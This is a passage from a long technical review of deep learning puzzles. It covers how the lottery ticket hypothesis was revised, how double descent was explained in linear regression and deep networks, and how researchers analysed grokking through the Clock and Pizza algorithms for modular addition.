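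| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% | 1.6% into training |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 73.7% | 73.4% | 5.5% into training |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 78.1% | 75.7% | 75.5% | 3.5% into training |

In the first three rows, the subnetwork is stable at the start and matches the full network. In the other four, it is unstable at the start, and the original weights help little or not at all. When Frankle and colleagues rewound those four to later points in training, they began to match the full network at about the time they became stable. Low learning rates and warmup, which had looked like arbitrary fixes in the first paper, also made the subnetworks stable.

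This explains much of the earlier disagreement, but it is still a correlation, because nobody had changed stability while holding everything else fixed. The correlation is also limited to the sparser networks. ResNet-20 subnetworks can match the full network with between 13.4% and 80% of the weights, but only those with about 51% or less start to match at the same point as they become stable.

### Refinement or retreat

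In the original explanation, a ticket wins because its random initial weights happen to be lucky. But a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for five epochs has processed more than six million images, so its weights are no longer random initial values. Frankle and colleagues recognized this and stopped calling rewound subnetworks "winning tickets", calling them "matching" subnetworks instead.

In *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets* (2021), Xiaolong Ma and colleagues call rewinding "fundamentally different from the essential research purpose" of the hypothesis. In their view, the original question was about a network's initial state and its connections, whereas rewinding tests how much training a subnetwork needs before it can be trained on its own. They also object that rewinding requires enough memory to train the full network first, while the original hypothesis offered the prospect of training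 a small network from the first update.

The amendment, however, had value beyond protecting the hypothesis from contrary results. It came with a stability test that separated the known successes from the known failures without using any information about whether the subnetwork matched the full one. It also led to new results on networks where the original method had failed. Frankle and colleagues mention that another group reused rewound subnetworks across several vision tasks, and that Frankle and Carbin, working with Alex Renda, used rewinding to prune networks at least as well as standard methods.

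The revision broadened the claim that these subnetworks exist but narrowed the claim about their cause. Sparse subnetworks that can finish training alone have now been found in much larger networks than before. Lucky starting values may explain the result in LeNet, but there is no evidence that they explain it in a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

The failures leave the original hypothesis unsupported at scale, but they do not strictly refute it. The hypothesis is only that a suitable mask exists, and iterative magnitude pruning is just one way to look for it. A network with 25 million weights has far too many possible masks for anyone to check them all.

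### What information the mask contains

A mask determines how many weights each layer keeps and which ones. In *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested whether it matters which weights are kept. In subnetworks that start from the original random weights, they shuffled the mask within each layer, so that every layer kept the same number of weights but in random places. Shuffling did not reduce the accuracy of VGG-19 or ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10.

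They also pruned networks using corrupted data, with random labels and scrambled pixels, and then trained the resulting subnetworks on the real data. These did as well as subnetworks pruned with the real data, so the pruning step had apparently extracted no useful information from the images.

Su and colleagues then skipped the pruning step. They chose a simple rule for how many weights to keep in each layer and picked the weights at random. With 90% of the weights deleted, these "random tickets" reached 93.77% accuracy with VGG-19, compared with 93.66% for lottery tickets and 93.70% for the full network.

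These results are damaging but narrower than they seem. The main experiments used one-shot pruning and standard training settings, and Frankle and Carbin had also found nothing special about the original weights under those conditions. Su and colleagues report, however, that iterative pruning hardly helped. A method that uses weights from later in training passed the same checks. So in these networks, the choice of individual weights starts to matter only after some training, which fits the rewinding results.

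More recent work suggests that a better search can find masks in which it matters which individual weights are kept. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) describes a method that learns a probability of keeping each weight, then keeps the weights with the highest probabilities. On ResNet-20, its tickets consistently beat versions with shuffled masks, versions with fresh random weights, and versions that kept the weights with the lowest probabilities. The gap was largest in very sparse networks. Different pruning methods kept fairly similar proportions of weights in each layer, so the advantage seems to come from the particular weights chosen. This evidence comes from a small network, but it shows that Su's result does not hold for every pruning method.

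### Tickets that relearn an old solution

If a good mask records which individual weights matter, it may also record much about the solution the full network found, because step 3 of the procedure uses the final weights. Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) argue in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* that this information is why tickets succeed.

Evci and colleagues started from the observation that sparse networks have poor gradient flow at the start of training, meaning roughly that the gradients are too weak to drive much learning. They found that winning tickets do not improve gradient flow, but instead relearn the solution of the pruned network they came from. As a result, tickets are poor at finding new solutions.

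Measurements in the first rewinding paper support the same conclusion. Frankle and colleagues trained subnetworks alone and measured how far their final weights were from those of the same connections trained inside the full network. For LeNet tickets with 10.7% of the weights, the distance was 48, compared with 76 for random subnetworks of the same size. For ResNet-20 at the standard learning rate, where the original weights gave no advantage, the corresponding distances were 54 and 53. So only the subnetworks that worked ended up closer to the full network's solution than random ones did.

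This considerably weakens the case for the conjecture that the full network learns well because it contains a winning ticket. The evidence from Evci and colleagues suggests that the ticket learns well because its mask leads training back to a solution the full network has already found. Both could be true, but if tickets depend on that earlier solution, their success is not evidence about how the full network found it.

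### The strong version and its proof

In a separate line of work, Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues found that a random network can contain a subnetwork that performs well without any training. By choosing only which random weights to keep in a large residual network, they matched the ImageNet accuracy of a smaller one trained in the normal way. The claim that such subnetworks exist in general became known as the strong lottery ticket hypothesis.

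In *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020), Eran Malach and colleagues proved that for any target ReLU network with bounded weights, a random network that is twice as deep and sufficiently wide will, with high probability, contain a subnetwork that computes almost the same function.

Suppose the target network has a weight of 0.37. Among a thousand random numbers between −1 and 1, there is probably one within 0.002 of it, so we can keep that one and delete the rest. To do this for every weight, the first version of the theorem required a network wider than the target by a factor of about d⁴l². For a target with l = 5 layers of d = 100 units each, that is 2.5 billion, ignoring constants. Later proofs reduced the factor to roughly the logarithm of d × l, or about 6 in this example, by adding several random weights together to approximate each target weight. Twenty random numbers have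 more than a million subsets, so at least one subset is likely to have a sum very close to 0.37.

The theorem is correct, but despite the paper's title it has little to do with Frankle and Carbin's experiments. Their tickets perform well only after training, whereas the theorem's subnetworks need no training. The proof also selects weights to imitate an existing target, so it does not show how to find a good subnetwork for an unsolved task.

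The theorem also doesn't support the conjecture about SGD, because its target can be any network of the right size, including a useless one. A wide enough random network therefore also contains a subnetwork that has memorized random labels, and another that classifies every cat as a truck. Since bad subnetworks are present too, the presence of a good one cannot explain why training arrives at something good.

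The theorem does reveal a weakness in the original hypothesis's wording. If the hypothesis requires only that a suitable mask exist, a wide enough network can satisfy it for reasons unrelated to learning. The 2018 result was interesting because such a simple procedure found the masks, and because they stopped working with fresh random weights.

### Frankle's later view

Frankle's doctoral thesis, also called *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2023), makes the narrower claim that trainable subnetworks exist from the start in small networks, and from a point less than 5% of the way through training in large ones. Changing either the connections or the weights of these subnetworks lowers their accuracy. Frankle still thought that pruning networks early might save most of the cost of training. But when he surveyed methods for pruning at the start of training, he found that the only useful information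 they provided was how many weights to keep in each layer, as Su and colleagues had also found.

By 2026 Frankle had lost interest in that goal. In *Embracing empiricism*, an interview by Scallan (2026), he says he knows of no good alternative to the original brute-force method. Some methods are more efficient, but they find worse subnetworks. Current chips are also built to multiply full blocks of numbers, so they gain little when individual weights are missing. "I don't think this is a problem worth working on today," he told Scallan, adding that when he sees new papers on lottery tickets, he generally tells people to find something more relevant.

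He thinks the work's lasting influence comes from its method. In 2018 some computer scientists, including one of the paper's reviewers, disliked claims about learning that were based on experiments without a proof, and he believes the paper helped make such work respectable. He does not think the field has come any closer to a clear answer to his original question of how and why neural networks learn.

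## Double descent: a real effect whose meaning changed

Frankle and Carbin had guessed that large networks learn well because they contain more possible winning tickets. Engineers already knew from experience that larger networks usually have lower test error, which textbook statistics did not predict. In double descent, test error falls as a model grows, rises to a peak at the size where the model can just fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. This pattern seemed to reconcile the engineers' experience with textbook statistics.

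### The textbook curve and its second half

Suppose a hundred researchers each collect their own training set from the same source and fit the same kind of model to it. For a given input, the average of their hundred predictions may differ from the correct value, and this difference is the bias. The predictions also differ from each other, and their spread is the variance. For squared error,

expected error = bias² + variance + noise in the labels

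A very small model has high bias because it cannot represent the pattern in the data. A larger one has less bias but more variance, because it also fits chance features of its training set. Textbooks therefore drew test error as a U-shaped curve and advised choosing the model at the bottom of the curve. *The Elements of Statistical Learning* warned that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

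In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) argued that the U-shaped curve is only the left half of a longer curve. The right half begins at the interpolation threshold, where a model is just large enough to fit the training data exactly.

Their clearest experiment used 10,000 MNIST digits. They turned each image into N numbers with fixed random functions, then used linear regression to predict the label from those numbers. Once N exceeds 10,000, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data exactly, so they took the set with the smallest sum of squares, the minimum-norm solution. As N grew, test error followed the usual U and then rose sharply, until at N = 10,000 the model could not recognize digits at all. Beyond that point, the error fell again, eventually below the bottom of the U.

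Belkin and colleagues found similar curves for random forests, boosted trees and two-layer networks. For networks trained on 4,000 digits, the threshold was at about 40,000 weights, or 50 hidden units. Below the threshold, they started each network from the trained weights of a smaller one, but above it they used random starting weights. When they used random starting weights for all the networks, the results varied much more, but the peak was still visible.

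They argue that the second descent happens because a larger model can fit the same data more smoothly. They fitted one curve to ten points using 40 random ReLU features, and another using 4,000. Both curves passed through all the points, but the second looked smoother, and the overall size of its coefficients, adjusted for their number, was about 159, compared with 695 for the first. With more features, a method that prefers small coefficients has a wider choice of curves that fit the data exactly.

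### Why the error peaks in linear regression

Linear regression is simple enough to calculate the whole curve. Suppose each example has p features, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that its label is

y = β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ + noise

The noise has variance s², and the squares of the true coefficients add up to r². A researcher estimates the coefficients from n examples. The excess error is the expected squared error on a fresh example, minus the unavoidable noise variance s². Because the features are independent with variance 1, the excess error equals the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) gives exact formulas for it.

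With fewer features than examples, least squares is right on average, so all the excess error comes from noise. To estimate one coefficient, the researcher needs its feature to vary in ways that the other features do not. The feature's values on the training set form a list of n numbers, which can vary in n independent directions. The other p − 1 features account for p − 1 of those directions, leaving n − p + 1. The noise in the estimate is s² divided by the squared length of what is left. On average, one over that squared length is 1/(n − p − 1), and there are p coefficients, so

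excess error = s² × p / (n − p − 1), for p below n − 1

With 100 examples and 50 features, 51 directions are left for estimating each coefficient after accounting for the other 49 features. With 90 features, only 11 are left, so a little noise in the labels can change the estimates a lot.

With more features than examples, the minimum-norm solution makes two kinds of error. The n examples reveal only n of the p directions in which the true coefficients could point, and the solution sets everything in the remaining directions to zero. On average this loses a share 1 − n/p of r². The solution also fits the noise exactly. Here the earlier argument applies with examples and features swapped: each example has p − n + 1 directions that the other examples do not share, and the more there are, the smaller the coefficients needed to fit its noise. Adding the two errors gives

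excess error = r² × (1 − n/p) + s² × n / (p − n − 1), for p above n + 1

Between these two ranges the expected error is infinite. The table gives the excess error for n = 100 and s² = r² = 1.

| Features | From noise | From unseen directions | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 99 to 101 | Infinite | At most 0.01 | Infinite |
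| 110 | 11.1 | 0.09 | 11.2 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.01 |

The error descends a second time, but not below its earlier minimum. Always predicting zero would give an excess error of 1, which is lower than any of the results with more features than examples. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that in this setting the lowest error always occurs with fewer features than examples.

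But the rows of the table are different problems, because the same total signal is spread over more and more features. In practice, a model usually grows by taking in features that already mattered. Belkin and colleagues also analysed this case, with 100 relevant features added in random order, 40 examples and a signal 25 times as strong as the noise. Their formula gives a total error, including unavoidable noise, of 1.04 with no features, 1.72 with 20, about 26 with 38, 1.57 with 60 and 0.67 with all 100. The largest model has the lowest error here, but it would not if the signal were less than about 1.7 times as strong as the noise, or if the researcher knew which features were most useful and added those first.

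Hastie and colleagues describe a case that favours large models even more. If every feature is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden variables, each new feature helps average out the noise, and past the threshold the error can keep falling indefinitely. Image data may be closer to this case, since many pixels reflect the same few objects.

The formulas also predict that adding data can increase the error, as *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) points out. With 100 features and r² = s² = 1, the excess error rises from 1.5 with 50 examples to 10.1 with 90, because the model is then close to the threshold.

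Double descent is consistent with the division of error into bias and variance. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, variance rises sharply near the threshold and can then fall. The textbooks were wrong only in assuming that variance always rises with the number of parameters.

### Deep networks, label noise and training time

The number of weights in a deep network is a poor guide to where the threshold lies. Belkin and colleagues expected a network to need about as many weights as training examples times classes to reach it, which is about a billion for ImageNet. But in the random-label experiments of 2016, a far smaller network had fit the random labels of 95% of the ImageNet photographs.

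In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues replaced the number of weights with "effective model complexity", the largest number of training examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. This measure depends on the labels and the length of training as well as on the network. Adding label noise or randomly altering the training images made the data harder to fit and moved the peak to larger networks, which a count of weights could not have predicted.

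"Deep Double Descent" trained ResNet-18s and five-layer convolutional networks of many widths on images, and six-layer transformers on translation. Some runs lasted 4,000 passes over the data. The table shows where test error peaked.

| Data and network | Added label noise | Peak as networks grow | Peak as training continues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | None | No | No |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10% to 20% | Yes | Yes |
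| CIFAR-10, convolutional, SGD | None | No | No |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, SGD | 10% to 20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | None | Yes | No |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 10% to 20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional | None | Yes | No |
| Translation, transformer | None | Yes | No |

On clean CIFAR-10 labels, the test error mostly levelled off near the threshold instead of rising. Nakkiran and colleagues think that any mismatch between the model and the data has the same effect as label noise, because a network that can barely fit its training set has to distort its whole function to do so. The CIFAR-100 and translation results support this when network size is varied. But every peak they found over the course of training involved labels they had deliberately corrupted.

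With such labels, the effect of training time depended on the network's size. Small networks improved throughout. Medium-sized ones, which could only just fit the data, improved and then got worse. In large networks, test error fell, rose and fell again, so longer training eventually undid the overfitting.

The effect of more data also depended on model size. Some translation models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000, because the extra sentences moved the threshold to about the size of those models. Some convolutional networks did not improve when trained on four times as many images.

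Nakkiran and colleagues hypothesized that raising effective complexity lowers test error when complexity is well below or well above the number of examples, but may raise or lower it when the two are close. They admit that they have no principled way to decide what counts as close, or how small a training error counts as almost none. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a defender can explain any unexpected rise in error by saying that complexity was still close to the number of examples.

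"Deep Double Descent" also reports that the effect often disappears if training stops at the best moment. The paper describes one exception, ResNets on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, and no case in which more data hurt when training stopped at that moment. Engineers who already stopped early therefore had little reason to notice the peak in test error. The paper still attracted attention well beyond specialists, and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger wrote a post about it.

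### Earlier sightings

Belkin and colleagues had offered several reasons why nobody seemed to have noticed the effect before. Statisticians usually worked with a small, fixed set of features. When they used more flexible models, they regularized them, and regularization hides the peak. The peak is also narrow enough to miss.

In fact, several people had noticed it. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, a letter to the journal that had published the 2018 paper, list the following cases:

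- In 1989 F. Vallet and colleagues found the peak in experiments with minimum-norm regression on artificial data, varying the number of examples.
- In 1990 Manfred Opper and colleagues proved, for very large models in particular settings, that the error falls on moving away from the point where examples and parameters are equal in number.
- In 1998 Marina Skurichina and Robert Duin improved a classifier at the threshold by adding purely random features.
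- In 2000 Duin published curves on real data that closely resemble those of 2018.

Vallet's group had also shown that regularization helps, so by 1990 researchers knew of the effect in linear models and had a partial theory and a remedy. Much of this work appeared in physics journals or at pattern recognition conferences, and it described the effect as a flaw in one method rather than a reason to build larger models.

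The rediscovery strengthens the claim that the effect exists, since groups with different data and aims kept finding the same peak. It also shows that an effect can look like a discovery about deep learning when it belongs to a much older and simpler method. Loog and colleagues credit the 2018 paper with going significantly further, for example by showing the curve in two-layer networks and forests. Nakkiran's team likewise acknowledged in a 2019 blog post, *Deep Double Descent* (Windows on Theory), that their starting point was not a new observation.

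### What the horizontal axis measured

The evidence from forests turned out to have a simpler explanation. A decision tree sorts the training examples into groups, called leaves, and predicts the average label of the leaf that a new input falls into. A tree cannot have more leaves than there are training examples, so Belkin and colleagues extended the curve past that limit by averaging more and more full-grown trees. They disclosed this, but it meant that the horizontal axis measured the size of one tree on the left and the number of trees on the right. Statisticians had long known that averaging more trees rarely makes predictions worse.

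Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, varied tree size and the number of trees separately. With the number of trees fixed, error either followed a U-shaped curve or fell and levelled off as tree size increased. With tree size fixed, adding trees only lowered the error. Double descent appeared when they joined the two curves, and they could move or remove the peak by switching from larger trees to more trees at a different point. The boosting experiment also combined two quantities on one axis. The axis first counted rounds of boosting, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones, and then counted independent boosted models to average.

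Linear regression is a less obvious case because it seems to have only one kind of parameter to count. But Curth and colleagues proved that minimum-norm regression with more features than examples is equivalent to a two-step method. The first step combines all the features into n summary features, where n is the number of examples, without using the labels. The second step fits n coefficients to those summaries by ordinary least squares. Beyond the interpolation threshold, extra features therefore improve the summaries without adding fitted coefficients. By varying the number of fitted summaries and the number of extra features separately, they could produce several peaks in test error, or a second descent in models that never fit their training data exactly. The second descent is therefore not inherently tied to the interpolation threshold.

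They also proposed a better way to count parameters. All three kinds of model predict a weighted sum of the training labels:

prediction = w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ

The weights depend on the input. The effective number of parameters is n times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over a set of inputs. For ordinary linear regression on its own training inputs, this gives exactly p, the actual number of parameters.

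The count can fall as a model grows. For example, if a tree is grown on 10,000 examples until each has its own leaf, it copies a single training label for a new input. One weight is 1, the others are 0, and the effective number of parameters is 10,000. If a forest averages 50 such trees and each copies a different label, each of those labels has a weight of 1/50. The squared weights add up to 1/50, and the effective number is 200. The forest has 50 times as many leaves as the tree but a fiftieth as many effective parameters. The count has to use test inputs because on a training input every tree copies that input's own label, which keeps the effective number at 10,000.

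When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against this count, all three double descent curves folded back into U-shapes.

This is a good argument against counting raw parameters, but it explains less than it seems to. If the label noise has variance s² and does not affect the weights, the variance of a prediction is s² times the sum of the squared weights. The effective number of parameters is then the variance in different units. In the regression example above, it is 100 times the table's noise column, or about 102 at 50 features, 1,000 at 90, 1,111 at 110 and 101 at 200. The error includes the variance, so the error must eventually rise as this count increases. The U-shape therefore mostly restates the explanation that variance causes the peak, rather than testing it independently. The count may still be useful, because researchers can compute it without knowing the test labels. Curth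 and colleagues give preliminary evidence that it can help choose among boosted models that all fit their training data.

They did not settle the question for deep networks. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) extended the count of effective parameters to small networks in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*. They treated each training step as a small linear change to the network's predictions, which let them write every prediction as a weighted sum of training labels plus a term that depends on the starting weights. They then trained networks with one hidden layer to tell cats from dogs. As the networks grew past the threshold, the effective number of parameters kept rising on training images but fell on test images. The method requires squared error and small training steps, and it would probably take too much computation for very large networks.

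Wilson reports a similar fall for another measure, effective dimensionality, in both a ResNet-18 and a linear model. Curth and colleagues object that this measure does not fall in linear regression once features outnumber examples, so the choice of measure is still disputed.

### How regularization removes the peak

Near the threshold, there are some directions in which the training examples barely vary. Least squares divides the noise by the amount of variation, so these directions produce huge errors. Ridge regression adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the loss, much like weight decay in a network. With the best λ, the excess error in the Gaussian setting is the average, over random training sets, of

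s² / (γ₁² + λ) + … + s² / (γₚ² + λ), where λ = p × s² / r²

Here γ₁², γ₂² and so on measure how strongly the training examples vary in each direction. Even if one of them is zero, its term is only s²/λ, so the total cannot exceed r². In the running example, with 100 training examples, the excess error is about 0.41 at 50 features, 0.59 at 90, 0.62 at 100, 0.64 at 110 and 0.78 at 200, with no peak.

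Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, derived this formula and used it to prove that in this setting more data never hurts a well-tuned model. A new example cannot reduce the variation in any direction, so no term can grow. In a related setting, they proved that a larger model is never worse. They also found that tuned regularization could remove the peak in convolutional networks. The proofs require features that vary equally in all directions, and the paper gives a counterexample with unusual data where more examples hurt a tuned model.

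Regularization isn't always better than an exact fit, however. Hastie and colleagues found that when the features are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables, the best λ shrinks to zero in very large models. An exact fit with small coefficients then does about as well as the best-tuned ridge regression.

### What the effect still taught

The 2018 experiments showed that a model can fit noisy data exactly and still predict well, sometimes better than the best model that does not fit it exactly. This contradicts the textbook warning about zero training error, and it remains true however the axis is labelled. This result matters more than the peak, so it is the best reply to the objection that double descent might seem to be an artefact of bad practice if tuning removes the peak and a different axis removes the second descent.

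Jeffares and van der Schaar doubt that double descent matters in practice, but they credit it with prompting useful work. Their examples include the theory of benign overfitting (which studies when fitting noise does no harm), a closer look at bias and variance, and new measures of complexity. One of those measures is their own, so the reinterpretation of double descent came partly from taking the puzzle seriously.

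### What researchers agree on now

Nobody seriously disputes that double descent exists. Researchers have reproduced it in many models, and *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports it in diffusion models too, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

Double descent is narrower in scope than the word "ubiquity" in the 2018 abstract suggested. The peak appears when a model can barely fit its training data, regularization is weak, and the data are noisy or do not suit the model. It also depends on the loss function. Loog and colleagues noted that support vector machines, which separate classes with the widest possible margin, showed no peak in the early studies. *Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation* (2025) likewise finds that the shape of the curve depends on the loss in models that predict the time until an event,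 such as a patient's death.

Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that the best-known studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size generally show no double descent. They suggest regularization as a reason, including early stopping and the implicit effect of SGD. A simpler reason for language models is that they usually never fit their training text exactly, so they do not reach the threshold. Their smooth improvement is therefore compatible with double descent but is not evidence of a second descent. In the theoretical model in *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (2026), the peak comes from fitting without regularization, not from the scaling law itself.

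Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, studied training with repeated data, where a model can reach the threshold. They fitted a formula to results from four kinds of network and to five published sets of language-model runs. It includes a term for overfitting,

c × N^γ / D^δ

where N is the number of weights, D the number of distinct training examples, and c, γ and δ are positive constants. The term grows with N, so for a fixed dataset there is one best size, after which the loss only rises. On 60,000 MNIST digits the best size was about 250,000 weights. The formula predicted held-out runs better than five rival formulas in 16 of 18 comparisons.

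Bryant and Liu saw no double descent peak. This may be because they recorded the lowest loss reached during each run, which amounts to early stopping, or because a narrow peak fell between the sizes they tested. Neither reason explains why the largest models did worse than medium-sized ones. They measured loss, whereas the 2019 image experiments counted misclassified images, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. But Bryant and Liu's results are a good reason not to assume that adding weights always helps once a network can fit its data.

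The cause of double descent is settled for linear regression and closely related models. For deep networks, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, concludes that a complete theory "remains elusive". Most of the evidence suggests that the linear explanation also applies to deep networks, at least in outline. In 2019, Nakkiran and colleagues found that averaging the predictions of several networks helped most near the threshold, as expected if each network responds to noise differently.

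## Grokking: a small puzzle taken apart inside the network

In some of the double descent experiments, test error fell a second time when training went on for longer. Grokking is a more extreme case, in which a network fits its training data, does no better than chance on new data for a long time, and then learns to get nearly all of it right. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this in *Grokking*.

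"Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" describes small transformers trained to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables. One table was division modulo 97, in which the numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no indication that 5 comes after 4. Trained on half the table, the network got nearly all of those entries right within 1,000 updates. On the other half, its accuracy barely moved until about 100,000 updates, and it came close to 100% only after nearly a million.

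The delay depended on the share of the table used for training. For another table, which listed the results of combining rearrangements of five objects, removing one percentage point from a training share of around 25% to 30% added 40% to 50% to the typical training time. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% makes training five to eight times as long. With much larger shares, training and held-out accuracy rose almost together. Weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other techniques. The network never generalized on one formula, x³ + xy² + y, even when trained on 95% of its table.

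### Addition as rotation

A year later, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network had learned, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It generalized after about 10,000 passes over this training data.

The network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds them by adding angles:

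1. Turn the inputs a and b into angles A and B, and represent each angle by its cosine and sine.
2. Combine them using the identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
3. Give each possible answer c, with angle C, the score cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C. This equals cos(A + B − C), which is largest when C matches A + B.
4. Do the same on several circles with different spacings, and add up the scores.

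For example, 4 + 8 modulo 10 is 2. On a circle with consecutive numbers 36° apart, the angle of 4 (A) is 144° and the angle of 8 (B) is 288°. Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.81 × 0.31) − (0.59 × −0.95) = 0.31 and a sine of 0.95. These are the cosine and sine of 72°, the angle of 2. The table adds a second circle, on which consecutive numbers are 108° apart.

| Possible answer | Score, 36° circle | Score, 108° circle | Total |
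| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.81 | −0.31 | 0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 9 | −0.31 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 6 or 8 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

On the first circle alone, 1 and 3 score almost as high as 2. Different wrong answers score high on the second circle, so only 2 scores well on both. With 113 numbers, the best wrong answer on any single circle scores 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer. The trained network used five circles.

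Power and colleagues had seen circles in plots of their networks' weights, but a circular pattern does not show that a network uses it. Nanda and colleagues tested this by changing the network and measuring the effect. Replacing 433 of its 512 hidden units with simple formulas in sines and cosines raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. The loss rose sharply when they deleted any one of the five circles' contributions to the scores, and fell by 70% when they deleted everything except those five contributions. The rest of the network's output had therefore been noise that slightly hurt performance.

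### Gradual change under a sudden jump

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues looked for it in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They used two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before a sudden change in performance. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five circles contribute to the scores. Excluded loss is the training loss with those circles removed, so it measures how well the network could do by memorization alone.

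For the first 1,400 passes, excluded loss fell along with training loss because the network was memorizing. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, training and test loss hardly moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network increasingly relied on the circles for answers it had previously memorized. Test loss dropped suddenly only afterward, between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as weight decay removed the rest of the memorized solution. Until then, the memorized part had outweighed the correct answers on new pairs.

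The jump in test performance therefore came at the end of a long, gradual change. But Nanda and colleagues could compute these measures only because they knew which five circles the finished network used. They acknowledge that the measures cannot predict when a jump will happen, and that each new task would need its own set.

### A second algorithm

Five months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can add in a different way. They called the method described above the Clock. The Clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, which a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that sets how much each input contributes. When Zhong and colleagues fixed attention so that all inputs counted equally, the network still learned to add, but by a method they called the Pizza.

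The Pizza also starts with circles, but it takes the midpoint between the two inputs' positions. On the 36° circle, the midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on one line through the centre, and every other sum has its own line. The network finds the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. This is difficult when the midpoint is close to the centre, and 4 and 9 are exactly opposite each other, so their midpoint reveals nothing. The score for an answer is

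|cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

The Clock's score lacks the first factor, so the two methods predict different outputs. In the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the output from each circle, and the Clock formula about 75%.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between these extremes. Strong attention produced Clocks and weak attention produced Pizzas. The boundary between them was fairly sharp and shifted as the network got wider. Many networks used neither. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% among networks with two to four layers.

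This narrows the claim but does not undermine the analysis of the original network. Good performance on modular addition is not enough to tell which algorithm a network uses. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a tiny transformer with 11,856 weights on arithmetic modulo 10 or less, and even that network did not form the expected circle.

Other researchers have extended the account to more tasks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) generalized it from addition to other group operations, such as combining permutations. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) explains multiplication, which had looked much messier inside the network. Modulo 7, for example, 2 equals 3² and 4 equals 3⁴, so a network can multiply them by adding the exponents. Arranging the numbers by exponent turned the messy pattern into a Clock. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition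 in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the various circuits for addition are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm.

### Three explanations of the delay

How the trained network adds does not explain why it memorizes first. Three prominent explanations differ on what should remove the delay between memorizing and generalizing.

| Proposed cause | Why generalization comes late | What should remove the delay |
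| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight norm | The weights are too large and shrink slowly | Keeping the weights small |
| Circuit efficiency | The better solution needs smaller weights but forms slowly | Making both solutions form equally fast |
| Lazy-to-rich shift | The network first relies on its random initial features | Making it learn new features from the start |

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) argued in *Omnigrok* that networks with large norms can fit the training data in many ways, most of which generalize badly. Solutions that generalize well lie in a range of smaller norms, and weight decay slowly moves the network there. In a simple test network, the time to generalize was inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay, as their theory predicts. Holding the norm at a small value almost eliminated grokking on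 an arithmetic task.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition between two circuits, or internal mechanisms, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. Weight decay favours the more efficient circuit, meaning the one that produces equally confident answers with a smaller weight norm. The norm needed to memorize grows with the number of examples, while the norm needed for a general rule stays the same. The generalizing circuit should therefore be more efficient above some critical dataset size.

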